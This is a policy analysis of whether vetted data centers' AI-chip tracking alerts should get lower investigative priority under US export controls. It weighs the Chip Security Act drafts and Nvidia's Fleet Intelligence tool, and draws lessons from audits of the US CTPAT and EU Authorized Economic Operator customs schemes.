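# Trusted-operator tiers for AI chip tracking: when vetted data centers' alerts get lower priority

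## What a trusted-operator tier would change in chip tracking

The United States restricts exports of the most powerful AI chips, the graphics processors (GPUs) that data centers use to train and run AI models. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs these controls, which mainly target China. A buyer can evade them by ordering chips for a permitted destination and then shipping them on to a prohibited one, or by letting a prohibited party use them where they are. Both count as diversion, which means sending a controlled chip to a place or party that its export authorization does not allow, or letting such a party use it.

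Chip tracking is one proposed answer. An exported chip would report its location or condition at intervals after the sale, and someone would investigate if the reports stopped or did not match the records. Congress is close to requiring some form of tracking through the Chip Security Act. Nvidia, the leading designer of such chips, already has software that can do some of this tracking.

A data center with tens of thousands of chips will produce many odd readings, most of them harmless, because its hardware is constantly breaking, being swapped or being moved. Under a trusted-operator tier, investigators would manage this volume by following up on alerts from vetted companies later, less often or only above a higher threshold. Customs agencies have long done something similar. The US scheme CTPAT, for example, lowers the risk scores of vetted traders. No such tier for chip alerts appears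 to be in operation, so its likely effects have to be inferred from the tracking methods and the draft laws.

### How a chip reports its location

In the simplest method, a landmark server (a trusted machine at a known location) sends the chip a challenge and times the reply. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes how to convert the delay into an estimate of the chip's distance from the server, then combine estimates from several servers to get the chip's position.

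Timing a chip's replies is better for confirming that the chip is near its approved site than for finding one that has left. Light in optical fiber covers roughly 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a reply that takes *t* milliseconds for the round trip comes from at most 100 × *t* kilometers away. A two-millisecond reply puts the chip within 200 kilometers. A slow reply proves far less, because the chip may be distant or the route may be congested.

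An operator can hide a chip's position by sending traffic over a longer route to increase the delay. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) warns that a smuggler can also shorten the delay with dark fiber (private cable off the public internet) and fast interconnects, making a chip seem to be somewhere else. This works when the conversion from time to distance assumes the slower speeds of ordinary internet routes. An adversary who takes over a landmark server can falsify the timings directly. The paper's remedies are a central registry that ties each chip to a specific location and a dense network of landmarks near the places where diversion is most likely.

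Location readings are imprecise even when no one has falsified them. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Georgetown University research group, puts their accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). Johor Bahru in Malaysia is across a narrow strait from Singapore, so a chip could move between the two countries there within the margin of error.

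Status reports instead come from software on the server that houses the chip. To use Nvidia's tool, Fleet Intelligence, the operator installs a small program on its GPU servers, and an online portal displays the fleet site by site, according to Nvidia's developer documentation. The portal flags errors and any power or temperature reading that crosses a threshold. It also offers attestation, a cryptographic check on the integrity of the hardware and software.

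Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool was voluntary at first, and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* pointed out that smugglers need not opt in. Nvidia changed course on 30 November 2026 and will require the tool at neoclouds (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out GPUs) outside the United States. Martin (2026) reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that the tool is free and already monitors more than 100,000 data center GPUs, and that Nvidia will keep visiting customer sites after shipment. Nvidia has given no start date, and according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, it has not disclosed an enforcement procedure or a penalty.

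According to TechRadar, the requirement is meant to let Nvidia verify the identity and location of hardware during BIS inspections. This is a check on request rather than a continuous stream of alerts to the government. As announced, the requirement names only non-US neoclouds, so it already separates customers by nationality and line of business, but not by vetting.

### What raises an alert

An anomaly is a reading that does not fit a chip's expected location, status or records. For example, the chip may have stopped reporting, it may seem to have moved, or its serial number or user may not match the registry. An anomaly becomes an alert when it reaches someone who must decide whether to investigate.

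The number of alerts depends heavily on which events the law requires license holders to report. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a replacement text proposed in July of that year, would have made them report "credible information" that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to a different user or had been tampered with. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), later offered by the bill's House sponsor, has a broader trigger. It would let the Commerce Department require a report whenever a tracking mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not gone to a forbidden destination. A missing confirmation could then trigger a report without any other reason for suspicion, so the number of reports would depend as much on the tracker's reliability as on the operator's honesty.

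Plenty of ordinary events look like diversion from the outside:

| Harmless event | What the tracker registers | What it could be mistaken for |
|---|---|---|
| A technician removes a failed board and fits a spare | Silence, then an unlisted serial number | Theft and substitution |
| A faulty unit goes back to the maker or a repair depot | Silence for weeks, or a reading from another country | Re-export |
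| The operator moves racks to another site before updating its records | A new location | Unauthorized transfer |
| A cable fails or traffic takes a longer route | Silence, or a delay that suggests greater distance | Removal, or an attempt to hide |
| A server loses its monitoring program in a reinstallation | Silence | Tampering |

Public figures on how often these events happen in AI data centers are hard to find, so the numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose that 0.1% of a fleet of 100,000 chips, about what Fleet Intelligence covers today, raise a false alert each day. That makes 100 false alerts a day, or 36,500 a year. If each takes two hours to resolve, the fleet needs 25 investigators working eight-hour shifts every day of the year. If smugglers also take 50 chips over the year and each missing chip raises one alert, about one alert in 730 would be real.

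Some of the alert load would go away without trusting any operator. A failed network switch might silence 500 chips at once, and an investigator can treat those alerts as a single incident. If an operator files a repair ticket before removing a board, the investigator already knows why it went silent. A tracker with a false-alert rate of 0.01% would cut the number of daily false alerts to ten. In each case, the priority falls because of something known about the event, and any operator could benefit. Here, a discount means the further reduction in priority that comes from the operator's status rather than from the alert itself.

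### Four forms of discount

A tracking system could give trusted operators' alerts lower priority by waiting longer before raising them. Suppose an ordinary operator's chip raises an alert after six hours of silence and a trusted operator's chip after 72. Most brief outages at trusted operators would end without an alert. A smuggled chip would stay silent and still trigger one, but 66 hours later, which is enough time to fly the chip to another continent. If the system discards records of silences shorter than the threshold, nobody can later see that one building had a suspicious run of two-day silences.

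Investigators could instead keep every alert and put the trusted operator's at the back of the queue. This does little harm as long as they clear the queue. But if they can close 60 alerts a day and other operators produce 70, they will never reach the trusted operator's 100, and that operator will in effect be exempt without anyone having decided to exempt it. A maximum waiting time would prevent this but require more staff.

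Another option is to let the operator investigate first, with perhaps five working days to account for the chip before an outsider steps in. The operator's technicians know which rack went down, and they could probably close most of the 100 daily alerts with a repair ticket or a photograph. But the operator would then control the evidence, and it has the most to lose from what that evidence shows. An employee who helped to remove the chips could also write the ticket. Huizenga's text has a mild version of this idea, since any reporting rule must allow "reasonable time for persons to verify or repair" the mechanism, but that allowance would go to everyone, vetted or not.

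Random checking keeps the threshold the same, but investigators open only a sample of alerts. At a rate of 10%, they would open ten of the day's 100 alerts, so a single diverted chip would have a one-in-ten chance of scrutiny. If 20 chips disappear and each raises a separate alert, the chance that investigators open at least one is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. Grouping alerts saves labor elsewhere, but here, combining the 20 into one incident would lower that chance to 10% unless large incidents were more likely to be sampled. The advantage of random checking is that a fair sample shows what share of an operator's alerts are harmless, which the agency can use to decide whether to keep the discount.

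An agency could combine these forms, for example by giving the operator five days to explain an alert and then auditing a tenth of its explanations. How far the agency could safely reduce scrutiny in any of these ways depends on what vetting and audits can establish about an operator.

### Permission to receive chips and lighter monitoring

Governments already trust some chip buyers more than others, but mostly in licensing, where an approved company may receive chips without a separate license for each shipment. A trusted-operator tier would instead reduce the scrutiny a company faces once the chips have arrived. The US validated end user program, which approves foreign companies in advance, eases licensing. So did its version for data centers, which BIS created in October 2024 and removed in November 2026.

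Most existing chip schemes extend trust only in licensing, and several tie that trust to closer monitoring. The May 2025 deals for large US chip exports to the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia imposed strict security and reporting requirements on a select group of end users, according to a legal briefing on Mondaq. The House Rules Committee draft raised the possibility of faster licensing for chips with enhanced security mechanisms. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at the server supplier International Computer Concepts, told Martin that his company would gladly adopt Fleet Intelligence if that helped its customers get approval. In all of these cases, companies accept monitoring in return for access. A trusted-operator tier would instead reduce monitoring based on a company's standing.

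Evidence that a company should receive a license only partly supports giving its tracking alerts lower priority. A license review assesses the buyer's identity and intentions, mostly at a single point in time. Monitoring checks whether 100,000 chips are still in place after years of repairs, staff turnover and perhaps a change of owner, and even an honest company can keep poor inventory records. Ownership, site security and the quality of record-keeping matter to both decisions, and an approval based on site inspections gives an investigator more information than one based on paperwork. Granting both the license and lower alert priority on the basis of a single vetting is risky, because tracking is the check most likely to reveal an error in that vetting, and lowering the priority of alerts weakens it.

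### The Chip Security Act

Republican Representative Bill Huizenga and Democratic Representative Bill Foster introduced the bill in the House in May 2025 as H.R. 3447. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, lists Senator Tom Cotton's S. 1705 as its companion. Cotton's original text would have required location verification within six months of enactment and made exporters report diversion or tampering to BIS, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Cotton Introduces Bill to Safeguard Advanced AI Chips*. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised H.R. 3447 on 26 March 2026, by a vote of 42 to 0 according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*.

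Both chambers then turned to the annual defense authorization bill. Huizenga offered his text as an amendment to the House version in June, while the Senate added the companion to its own version through a manager's amendment, a package of changes from the bill's managers. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported that, as of November, the Trump administration had discussed the measure with lawmakers but had not endorsed it. Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last necessary approval in early December. People familiar with the talks told Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, that the measure had changed little. At that point negotiators had not released the final defense package, and neither chamber had voted on it.

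Huizenga's June text, the fullest recent wording available, would give the Commerce Department 210 days to report to Congress on suitable mechanisms, 270 days to propose rules and a year to finish them. If it were enacted at the end of 2026, binding rules might not come until the end of 2027. It covers data center chips sent abroad but not those inside the United States. It does not direct the department to require kill switches, geofencing or physical changes to hardware for location checks.

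Neither the July 2025 draft nor the June 2026 text would lower the priority of alerts from vetted operators. The June text does favor some operators in its definition of a "chip security mechanism", which includes location checks by landmark server, on-site audits, and periodic attestations that all the chips are accounted for. The attestations must come from a US-headquartered company, its subsidiary, or an entity that the Secretary of Commerce determines to be reliable. The US-headquartered company must certify continuous and secure control over the chips, including their operation, repair and disposal.

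The 2025 draft limited an earlier form of this option to US-headquartered companies and their subsidiaries, and did not mention repair or disposal. The newer text sets stricter requirements for what such a company must control, but allows more entities to attest. Its condition about secure control covers US-headquartered companies and their subsidiaries but not the "reliable" entities, so the Commerce Department would apparently have to decide what to require of them.

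Attestation could reduce scrutiny of a qualifying operator more than giving its alerts lower priority would. A company that certifies its inventory every few months, with no landmark checks, produces no daily location alerts to rank or sample. The government would learn of a missing chip at the next count, if the company counted honestly. However, under the June text, the Secretary could still verify the location of any exported chip and keep a registry of chips and their users. Eastland's description of the negotiated bill mentions "location tracking or inventory monitoring", which suggests that an alternative to location checks survived the talks.

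The Commerce Department could also create a formal tier later by regulation. Huizenga's text would allow the required mechanisms to vary "by geographical region and by party", in light of national security, foreign policy and the assessed risk of diversion. The department could therefore require less of vetted operators, or more of operators in places where chips tend to go missing.

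## CTPAT: lighter cargo inspection for vetted traders

US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) has run something close to a trusted-operator tier for more than two decades, the Customs Trade Partnership Against Terrorism (CTPAT). CBP vets companies that move goods into the country and can then lower the risk scores of their cargo, which makes an inspection less likely. CTPAT is the closest working model for giving vetted data centers' alerts lower priority, because an officer choosing which containers to open has much the same problem as an investigator choosing which chip alerts to pursue.

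CBP started CTPAT in November 2001 as a voluntary partnership, and Congress wrote it into law in the SAFE Port Act of 2006. The program had almost 11,000 participants by August 2025, according to *Supply Chain Security* (2026), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO). Importers made up 30% of them, while foreign manufacturers and trucking companies on the Canadian border made up 18% each. By CTPAT's own count, its participants accounted for more than 51% of US imports by value in fiscal 2023.

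### From application to a lower risk score

A company applies online, signs an agreement with CBP and has 60 days to submit a security profile. In the profile, the company assesses itself against minimum criteria for its trade, which cover areas such as container seals, staff screening and building access. GAO's *Supply Chain Security* (2008) describes the two checks that follow. In certification, CBP compares the profile with the criteria, within 90 days where feasible. In vetting, it searches the company's customs record for violations that might rule out benefits. A company that passes both checks enters Tier 1 and can move up to Tier 2 or 3 after validation, a later visit by a CBP specialist.

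| Tier | What CBP has checked | What the law allows in return |
|---|---|---|
| 1, certified | The security profile and customs record, on paper | A limited cut in the risk score |
| 2, validated | The practices themselves, in a visit due within a year of certification | Larger cuts in the score, fewer examinations, and priority when CBP does search |
| 3, exceeding | Practices that go beyond the minimum criteria | Further cuts, and faster release of cargo at every threat level |

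The score comes from the Automated Targeting System, software that applies hundreds of rules to the data on each arriving container. CBP requires an examination of every shipment that it rates as high-risk. At Tier 1, the law caps the reduction at 20% of the high-risk threshold. If the threshold were 200 points, the largest reduction would be 40. A container that scores 230 would then drop to 190 and avoid the mandatory examination, while one that scores 250 would drop to 210 and still have to undergo it.

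Subtracting points from a member's score has the same effect as raising that member's threshold, which is one form a chip-alert discount could take. The cap ensures that strong evidence against a shipment outweighs the company's status. GAO's summary of the law lists no cap for Tiers 2 and 3. Officers may still examine any shipment for their own reasons, whatever its score.

Few companies reach Tier 3, the top tier. By the end of 2007, CBP had validated 2,512 importers. It placed 2,219 in Tier 2 and 233 in Tier 3, and suspended or removed the other 60. At that time, the tiers applied only to importers. Truckers, brokers and other trades made up about 52% of members. They received all their benefits when CBP certified them, before any visit, because CBP officials could not think of further benefits to give them.

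CBP aimed to examine CTPAT importers' cargo 3.5 times less often than other importers' cargo, and GAO recorded CBP's measured ratios as 4.1 in fiscal 2005, 3.4 in 2006 and 3.5 in 2007. At a ratio of 3.5, members' cargo is examined about 29% as often as nonmembers'. Only part of that gap is due to membership itself, since an established importer of routine goods would probably score well without CTPAT.

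Those ratios are also old. GAO's *Supply Chain Security* (2017) examined the reporting tool that CBP had used since 2012 to compare examination rates and processing times for members and non-members. The tool's data were so unreliable that CBP could not determine to what extent members were receiving the benefits it advertised. CBP finished correcting the affected member accounts in March 2019, but the 2026 audit gives no newer ratio.

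### What a validation visit can establish

A validation visit lasts four to twelve hours, and the company gets at least 30 days' notice. Beforehand, the specialist researches the company's sites and trade routes, discusses which sites to visit with the company, and gets approval from the program director. During the visit, the company explains its risks and precautions, and the specialist asks questions, reads documents and tours the facility. The law requires another validation at least every four years. In between, the company updates its profile once a year, and as of 2008 specialists did not have to verify the changes.

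Specialists do not test whether the precautions work. GAO accepted in 2008 that direct testing was impractical, because the scheme is voluntary, staff are limited and CBP has little jurisdiction over companies abroad. Specialists can therefore confirm on a visit that a warehouse has a written procedure for container seals and that its staff can produce the seal log, but not that the procedure would stop a smuggler with inside help. An inspector at a data center could learn more in the same time by picking racks at random and comparing serial numbers with the registry.

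Companies often had better evidence of their own, such as internal audits or inspections by outside firms. CBP's validation questionnaire included questions about these, but specialists did not have to use the results, and none of the 11 interviewed by GAO did. The questionnaire ran from about 250 to more than 900 lines. Specialists could skip questions they thought irrelevant, and the software filled every blank with "no". Nobody could tell afterwards whether a "no" meant that the company lacked a safeguard, that the safeguard did not apply, or that the specialist had skipped the question.

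At the time of the 2008 audit, China did not allow CBP staff in to validate suppliers, so companies that imported only from China could not receive the highest benefits. CBP tried to get around this with a one-year trial of private validators that Congress had ordered. It approved 11 firms and found 304 eligible members, but by December 2007 only 14 had expressed interest and one had gone through with it. Members objected to paying for the visit and to showing business data to a third party. A trusted-operator tier for chips would face the same access problem wherever a host government refuses inspectors, and operators might be just as reluctant to open their records to a private auditor.

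### What the 1% figure measures

GAO did its latest audit between October 2024 and January 2026, under a 2024 law requiring it to assess CTPAT's effectiveness. The auditors analyzed individual records for fiscal 2020 to 2024 from CBP's seizure database, CTPAT headquarters' log of incidents involving members, and the files on suspensions and removals. They also read the case histories of five randomly chosen members involved in incidents, and interviewed headquarters officials.

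The seizure database listed about 215,000 security incidents in the cargo supply chain, mostly involving counterfeit goods, drugs and other prohibited items. CTPAT participants were involved in an estimated 2,200 of them, or about 1%. Those participants numbered 480, about 4% of the membership, and 320 of them had only one incident.

The 1% depends heavily on which incidents are counted. Express carriers, which deliver parcels door to door, account for 173,972 of the incidents, or 81%. GAO's list of trades eligible for CTPAT has no separate category for them, although an express company could perhaps join under another heading. Without express carriers, 40,969 incidents remain. If none of the members' 2,200 incidents involved express parcels, members would account for about 5% of that remainder.

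Import value is a poor measure of how many chances there are to make a seizure, since one container of machinery can be worth more than thousands of parcels. So although even 5% looks low for companies that bring in half of all imports by value, a fair comparison would use incidents per inspected shipment for both members and non-members, which the audit doesn't give. CBP also inspects members' cargo less, so it will miss more of what should be seized.

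The overall share also hides large differences between trades. CTPAT's log has 208 entries for rail carriers, and the seizure database has 323 incidents on trains. These counts aren't directly comparable, because the log includes people found entering the country illegally, while the database includes those cases only if officers also seized something. Even if all 112 such cases in the log happened on trains, 96 rail entries would remain, which suggests a share far above 1%. Members may carry most of the rail cargo, so this doesn't necessarily mean that vetted railways are worse than others.

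Air and sea carriers make up less than 1% of CTPAT participants but about 60% of the log's entries, counted by participant. The 31 air carriers in the log average about 29 entries each, while the 49 importers average just over one. A carrier moves goods for many customers and may not know that one of their parcels contains drugs. CBP officials told GAO that staff may log every participant connected with an incident before determining who was at fault. Large data centers would face the same problem, because an operator with 100,000 chips will have more incidents than one with 1,000, and a customer may have caused some of them.

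Changes in record-keeping can affect incident counts as much as changes in behavior. Incidents involving members rose from 245 in fiscal 2023 to 1,043 in fiscal 2024. Officials explained that the program had begun logging seizures of fentanyl ingredients and small trademark violations around that time. Intellectual property cases rose from none to 374 in one year, while drug cases fell from 200 to 99. An agency that used the raw total to decide how much to reduce inspections would have concluded that its vetted companies had become four times as risky.

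The log also has gaps, because it covers only what headquarters staff find in their daily search of seizure records and other CBP systems. Incidents that field offices discover, or that companies report themselves, go into a separate system as narrative notes, and nobody adds them to the count. CTPAT's acting director believed that companies rarely report themselves, but officials had no figures. The log can also overcount, because staff make a separate entry for each participant involved, so one seizure can appear several times. It has no description of what officers seized for 1,493 records, 39% of the data. GAO judged the log good enough for approximate totals, so the 1% figure is approximate at best.

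### What CBP did after incidents

CBP's written guidance requires CTPAT staff to carry out a post-incident analysis every time a member turns up in the seizure records. The analysis determines how the contraband got in, whether the member was to blame and whether to suspend or remove the member. Staff completed 35 analyses for the estimated 2,200 incidents in five years.

Officials told GAO that staff conduct these analyses only when program leaders direct them to, after asking the company for more information. They called the written guidance outdated and said they had begun discussing an update in April 2025. Selecting cases is defensible, since fully investigating every small trademark seizure would be a poor use of staff, but CBP had no written criteria for selecting them. In the five case histories, GAO found eight incidents that staff had decided not to investigate, and the records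 contained no reason for any of these decisions.

One of those histories belongs to an air carrier that GAO does not name. In September 2021, officers seized prescription medication in a case involving the carrier. CTPAT staff recorded, without further explanation, that they would not analyze the incident, and the carrier kept its membership. Another 37 incidents followed before CBP suspended the carrier in October 2023. The carrier was involved in three more during its suspension and another on the day CBP reinstated it in April 2024. By the end of September 2024, it had been involved in 76 incidents since its return, and GAO found no further enforcement action against it in that period.

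Some of that last jump may come from the new recording practice, since entries for all CTPAT air carriers rose from 99 in fiscal 2023 to 428 in fiscal 2024. The low count during the suspension is harder to explain, because a suspended company should lose its lighter inspections, which ought to lead to more seizures. Perhaps staff who search for incidents involving members paid less attention to a carrier whose membership was suspended, but GAO offers no explanation. The audit also doesn't establish that the carrier was to blame for any of the smuggling. CBP was responsible for finding that out, and the carrier's record shows that CBP chose not to in September 2021.

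CTPAT's rules ease only screening, and members caught up in a seizure are supposed to face a full inquiry. In practice, those inquiries were more lenient for members too. A chip tier could go wrong in the same way. Its rules might lower the priority of alerts raised when a trusted data center goes silent for a few hours, and investigators used to harmless alerts from that operator might then accept a weak explanation for a chip that really is missing.

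CBP's planning made this more likely. Officials told GAO that they had never projected the workload from incidents involving members, partly because they expected no such incidents. CTPAT had 157 staff in July 2025, including those at headquarters. Revalidating 11,000 companies every four years requires about 2,750 visits a year. That would occupy about 138 specialists at the 20 visits each that CBP assumed in 2007, though virtual visits may have reduced the load since. Still, 2,200 incidents over five years come to fewer than three per employee per year, so a staff shortage cannot fully explain why only 35 analyses were completed.

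Suspensions and removals were more common than full investigations. According to GAO's figures, CBP suspended or removed 166 of the 480 participants involved in incidents, or 35%. Officials said they prefer to help a company fix its weaknesses first and decide each case on its circumstances. The count is uncertain because GAO found 30 instances among the 166 records in which the same suspension appeared to be recorded more than once. If each instance added one extra record, 136 actions remain, and the share falls to about 28%. Another 59 records did not give the type of incident, and in seven cases a record was missing. GAO considered the data too unreliable for the analysis it had planned.

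Most of these companies apparently lost their status without a post-incident analysis, since there were only 35 analyses. A company could thus be suspended without a full inquiry, while another faced no action after dozens of incidents. Similar inconsistency in chip tracking would make it risky for an operator to report its own missing chips, because it couldn't predict how the agency would respond.

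### Which faults CBP fixed

Until February 2004, a company's cargo qualified for lighter scrutiny under CTPAT as soon as CBP received the company's signed agreement. After that, CBP reviewed the company's security profile and customs record first, but GAO's *Cargo Security* (2005) found that companies still received benefits before anyone had checked whether their profiles were accurate. In the program's first three years, CBP had validated about 10% of certified members. It had also dropped its goal of validating all of them within three years because membership had grown too fast.

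The validations CBP did conduct were lenient. It agreed on the scope and method of each one with the company, looked at only a few of the safeguards in the company's profile, and had no written guidance on how much checking was enough.

CBP corrected much of this within three years. It replaced general guidelines with minimum criteria for nine of ten trades, tied importers' larger benefits to validation, and increased its number of specialists from 41 to 156. By the end of 2007, it had validated 79% of certified members. These changes followed directly from GAO's recommendations and the 2006 law.

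Follow-up was harder to fix. In 2008, GAO asked CBP for typical validation reports and received three. In two of them, CBP told the company that it qualified for Tier 2 or 3 but also listed changes it still had to make, such as obtaining proof that its business partners met the criteria. Benefits did not depend on making these changes, and specialists did not have to check that the company had made them. From October 2007, CBP did track whether staff completed post-incident analyses within 30 days, with a goal of 100%. Eighteen years later, one of GAO's main findings was that these analyses were missing.

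Each audit found a new problem with CBP's record-keeping. The member files that GAO saw in 2005 were too incomplete to show whether CBP had followed its own procedures. CBP then built a central database, the Portal, but in 2008 it lacked 13 of the 27 items that GAO needed to trace companies through the process. After an update in August 2015, the software sometimes changed the dates of members' certifications or security profiles. Field offices also tracked validations in separate records, each in its own way. After the 2017 audit, CBP gave them a common worksheet and procedure, and GAO closed the related recommendation as implemented. The 2026 audit found errors in the incident log and the enforcement records, where staff still entered data by hand.

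CBP also seems to have forgotten duties it once carried out. The SAFE Port Act requires an annual plan that matches CTPAT's resources to its workload. CBP issued an annual plan update in 2007 to meet the new law, but officials told the 2026 auditors they had not known of the requirement. They also said CBP's 2020 update of the minimum criteria was the first since 2001, but GAO had earlier listed new criteria that took effect between March 2005 and November 2007. The law requires an annual review of the criteria, and CBP could not document any since 2020.

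No audit has found a working measure of whether CTPAT makes cargo safer. GAO asked for measures of results in 2003, 2005, 2008 and 2026. CBP has instead tracked validations, examination rates and member satisfaction, and it has not published a strategic plan for the scheme since November 2004. Without proper measures, members keep their lower scores by default. GAO points out that such measures might show CBP that members' involvement in incidents had not improved and that they should not be getting lower scores.

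Limited funding may explain part of the pattern. CTPAT's budget fell from about $55 million in fiscal 2007 to $40.5 million a year from 2020 to 2025, not adjusted for inflation. Membership grew by more than a third between the end of 2007 and 2025, while staffing stayed roughly level. A large trusted tier needs staff to check that its members still deserve trust, and the savings from fewer inspections are easier to see than the cost of those checks.

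### CBP's response and the case for the scheme

The Department of Homeland Security, CBP's parent department, agreed with all six recommendations in the 2026 audit. They ask CBP to:

- assign responsibility for complete incident data, including reports from field offices and companies;
- write risk-based criteria for investigations and penalties, and document each decision;
- correct the enforcement records;
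- review the minimum criteria every year;
- plan staffing each year, including for incidents;
- adopt a five-year plan with measures of results.

The department objected only to the point about the staffing plan, arguing that CTPAT already had a plan for revalidations. GAO replied that the law separately requires a plan for the whole workload. The department then promised a full plan that would also cover incidents. GAO lists all six recommendations as open, meaning it has not yet confirmed that CBP has carried them out.

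The trade consultancy CT Strategies reads the same audit more favorably. It argues that the 1% figure supports treating CTPAT members as lower-risk, though it concedes that they still pose some risk. The firm has a commercial interest in the trade, but its argument has some merit. About 96% of participants had no recorded incident in five years, and even after the corrections above, nothing in the audit shows that members are more dangerous than other companies. But the data don't show how much safer members are, and how much less inspection they should get depends on that.

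CBP defended CTPAT in its reply to the 2005 audit. It argued that the program was a voluntary partnership, that GAO put too much weight on validation, and that giving lower risk scores to companies that take security seriously frees inspectors for riskier cargo. It also said CTPAT was only one of several layers of protection. GAO answered that layers help only if each one works, and that a weak validation process could undermine the others because members' cargo is much less likely to be inspected. This objection is stronger for chip tracking if the tracker is the main check left after export.

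A voluntary scheme can also cover foreign factories, which American customs officers have no general right to enter. A company that joins CTPAT agrees to let them validate its practices, and CBP encourages it to bring in its foreign suppliers. Certification also has commercial value beyond lighter inspection, because importers prefer certified partners. In a University of Virginia survey of members published in 2007, more than half of the responding companies that were not importers had joined because their business partners required it. Only 29% of members replied, so the exact share is uncertain. If large customers insisted on trusted status for data centers, operators would have similar reasons to earn it, and to fear losing it if the agency was willing to take it away.

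## Authorized Economic Operators: certification in the EU and beyond

In most other customs schemes like CTPAT, a company that customs has certified as reliable is called an Authorized Economic Operator (AEO), after a model set by the World Customs Organization (WCO). The EU's version is useful for thinking about chip tracking because it is adding a tier in which customs gets continuous access to a company's data in return for fewer checks, and because it makes 27 national authorities accept one another's vetting.

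### The international model and the EU criteria

The WCO adopted its SAFE Framework of Standards in June 2005 and introduced the AEO program in 2007, according to the European Commission's *Authorised Economic Operator (AEO) programme*. The International Chamber of Commerce (ICC, 2024) traces such schemes to the aftermath of the September 11 attacks, when governments wanted tighter supply chains without slower trade. The framework has three pillars: cooperation among customs authorities, between customs and business, and between customs and other government bodies. AEO certification comes under cooperation with business, and national authorities do the vetting. The WCO's 186 members can now use an edition of the framework from 15 September 2025, according to Freight News' *WCO publishes its new SAFE Framework of Standards*.

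In the EU, a company applies to the customs authority of the country where it is established. The criteria in the EU's new customs code appear in the Council of the European Union's *Position of the Council at first reading* (2026), the text that the European Parliament approved that September:

- Compliance: no serious business crimes, and no serious or repeated breaches of customs law, tax rules or other laws that customs applies.
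- Records: a system that gives the company close control over its goods and lets customs check them, with instructions to staff to report suspicious movements.
- Solvency: enough money to meet its commitments.
- Competence: practical standards or professional qualifications that suit the work.
- Security: safeguards covering buildings, access, logistics, staff and business partners.

A company can hold either or both of two authorizations, which both require compliance, record-keeping and solvency. The authorization for customs simplifications also requires competence, and it gives access to easier procedures. The authorization for safety and security requires the company to meet security standards instead of competence standards, and it brings lighter treatment in security checks.

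A trusted tier for chip tracking could borrow most of this list. Record-keeping would matter most, because an operator that cannot match serial numbers to racks cannot explain its alerts. Solvency would also matter, though less obviously, because a failing cloud company has a strong reason to sell its chips quickly to whoever will pay.

Under the new code, AEOs must monitor their own compliance after certification, and customs must carry out an in-depth check at least every three years, including a site visit and a review of internal records. The Council's text identifies companies established in the EU for less than three years as potentially riskier. If a company stops meeting the criteria, customs should act "without undue delay".

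Customs authorities can suspend, revoke or cancel the status of companies that repeatedly break the rules, according to Eunews (2026). Such companies may also face fines of 1% to 6% of the value of their imports over the previous 12 months. A company that imports €200 million of goods a year would risk a fine of €2 million to €12 million, as well as the loss of lighter checks.

### How far the status reduces checks

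The new code gives AEOs "more facilitation measures than other economic operators" in customs controls and requires customs to take their status into account "favourably" when managing risk. Neither phrase sets a number like the 20% cap for CTPAT's lowest tier, and the code leaves the details of lighter controls to later Commission rules.

AEOs handled more than 80% of the EU's exports and about three-quarters of its imports in 2023, according to The Irish Times' *Trusted traders scheme need more clarity, European auditors warn* (2023). CTPAT covers only about half of US imports by value. Current public figures for the number of AEOs, how often customs checks their goods and how many lose their status are hard to find, so it is uncertain how much AEO status reduces checks in practice.

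The share of trade that a tier covers largely determines how far a lower inspection rate for its members can raise the rate for everyone else. Suppose officers can inspect 1,000 of every 100,000 consignments, or 1%, and AEOs send 75,000 of the 100,000. If officers halve the rate for AEOs to 0.5%, they inspect 375 AEO consignments and have 625 inspections left for the other 25,000, a rate of 2.5%. If AEOs sent only 10,000 consignments, the same cut would raise the rate for everyone else to 1.06%.

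A tier therefore frees much inspection capacity only when it covers much of the traffic, and then most of the traffic gets lighter inspection. Shifting inspections to unvetted companies also helps only if the vetted ones are safer. If 100 illegal consignments were spread evenly across the 100,000, officers would find one on average whether or not they inspected vetted companies less. A chip tier that included the largest cloud companies would probably resemble the EU scheme, with most of the tracked chips inside it.

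### The auditors' findings

The European Court of Auditors (2023), the EU's external auditor, called the AEO scheme a "solid customs programme with untapped potential and uneven implementation" in the title of its report. It examined whether the Commission had provided a sound framework and whether member states applied it properly. The audit covered the Commission and five countries (Belgium, Denmark, Spain, Ireland and the Netherlands) from 2019 to 2022 and included a survey of AEOs.

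Only 60% of the AEOs surveyed had noticed fewer controls, according to Agence Europe's *Court of Auditors says that common transit system is not correctly applied*. (The headline confuses the AEO scheme with the EU's transit system.) A company that was rarely inspected before certification might not notice a reduction, so the other 40% did not necessarily miss out. But the auditors found that some countries gave the benefits only to AEOs with particular roles in the supply chain. Two companies could pass the same vetting and get different treatment because one imported the goods and the other carried them. Designers of a chip tier would need to decide early whether to give trusted status to the company that owns the chips, the one that runs the building, or both.

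Vetting also varied between countries. The criteria exclude companies with "serious" or "repeated" infringements, and an auditor told The Irish Times that each country the team visited understood those words differently. A company with several late declarations might therefore pass in one country and fail in another. The European Commission's *Authorised Economic Operators Guidelines* (2016) explain how to apply the rules but are not legally binding.

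The auditors also criticized the European Commission for not checking compliance closely enough. The Commission's reply, *The Authorised Economic Operators* (2023), cites its visits to every member state between 2019 and 2022. The new code nevertheless accepts part of the criticism, giving the auditors' findings on divergent national practices and monitoring as the reason for the three-yearly checks.

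The code's list of criteria still doesn't define "serious" or "repeated". It leaves the details of applying the criteria to further Commission rules, so a company's chances of certification may still depend on where it applies. Neither the survey result nor the differences in interpretation show how often AEOs break the law, which an agency would need to know to decide how far to lower the priority of trusted operators' alerts.

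### The "Trust and Check" tier

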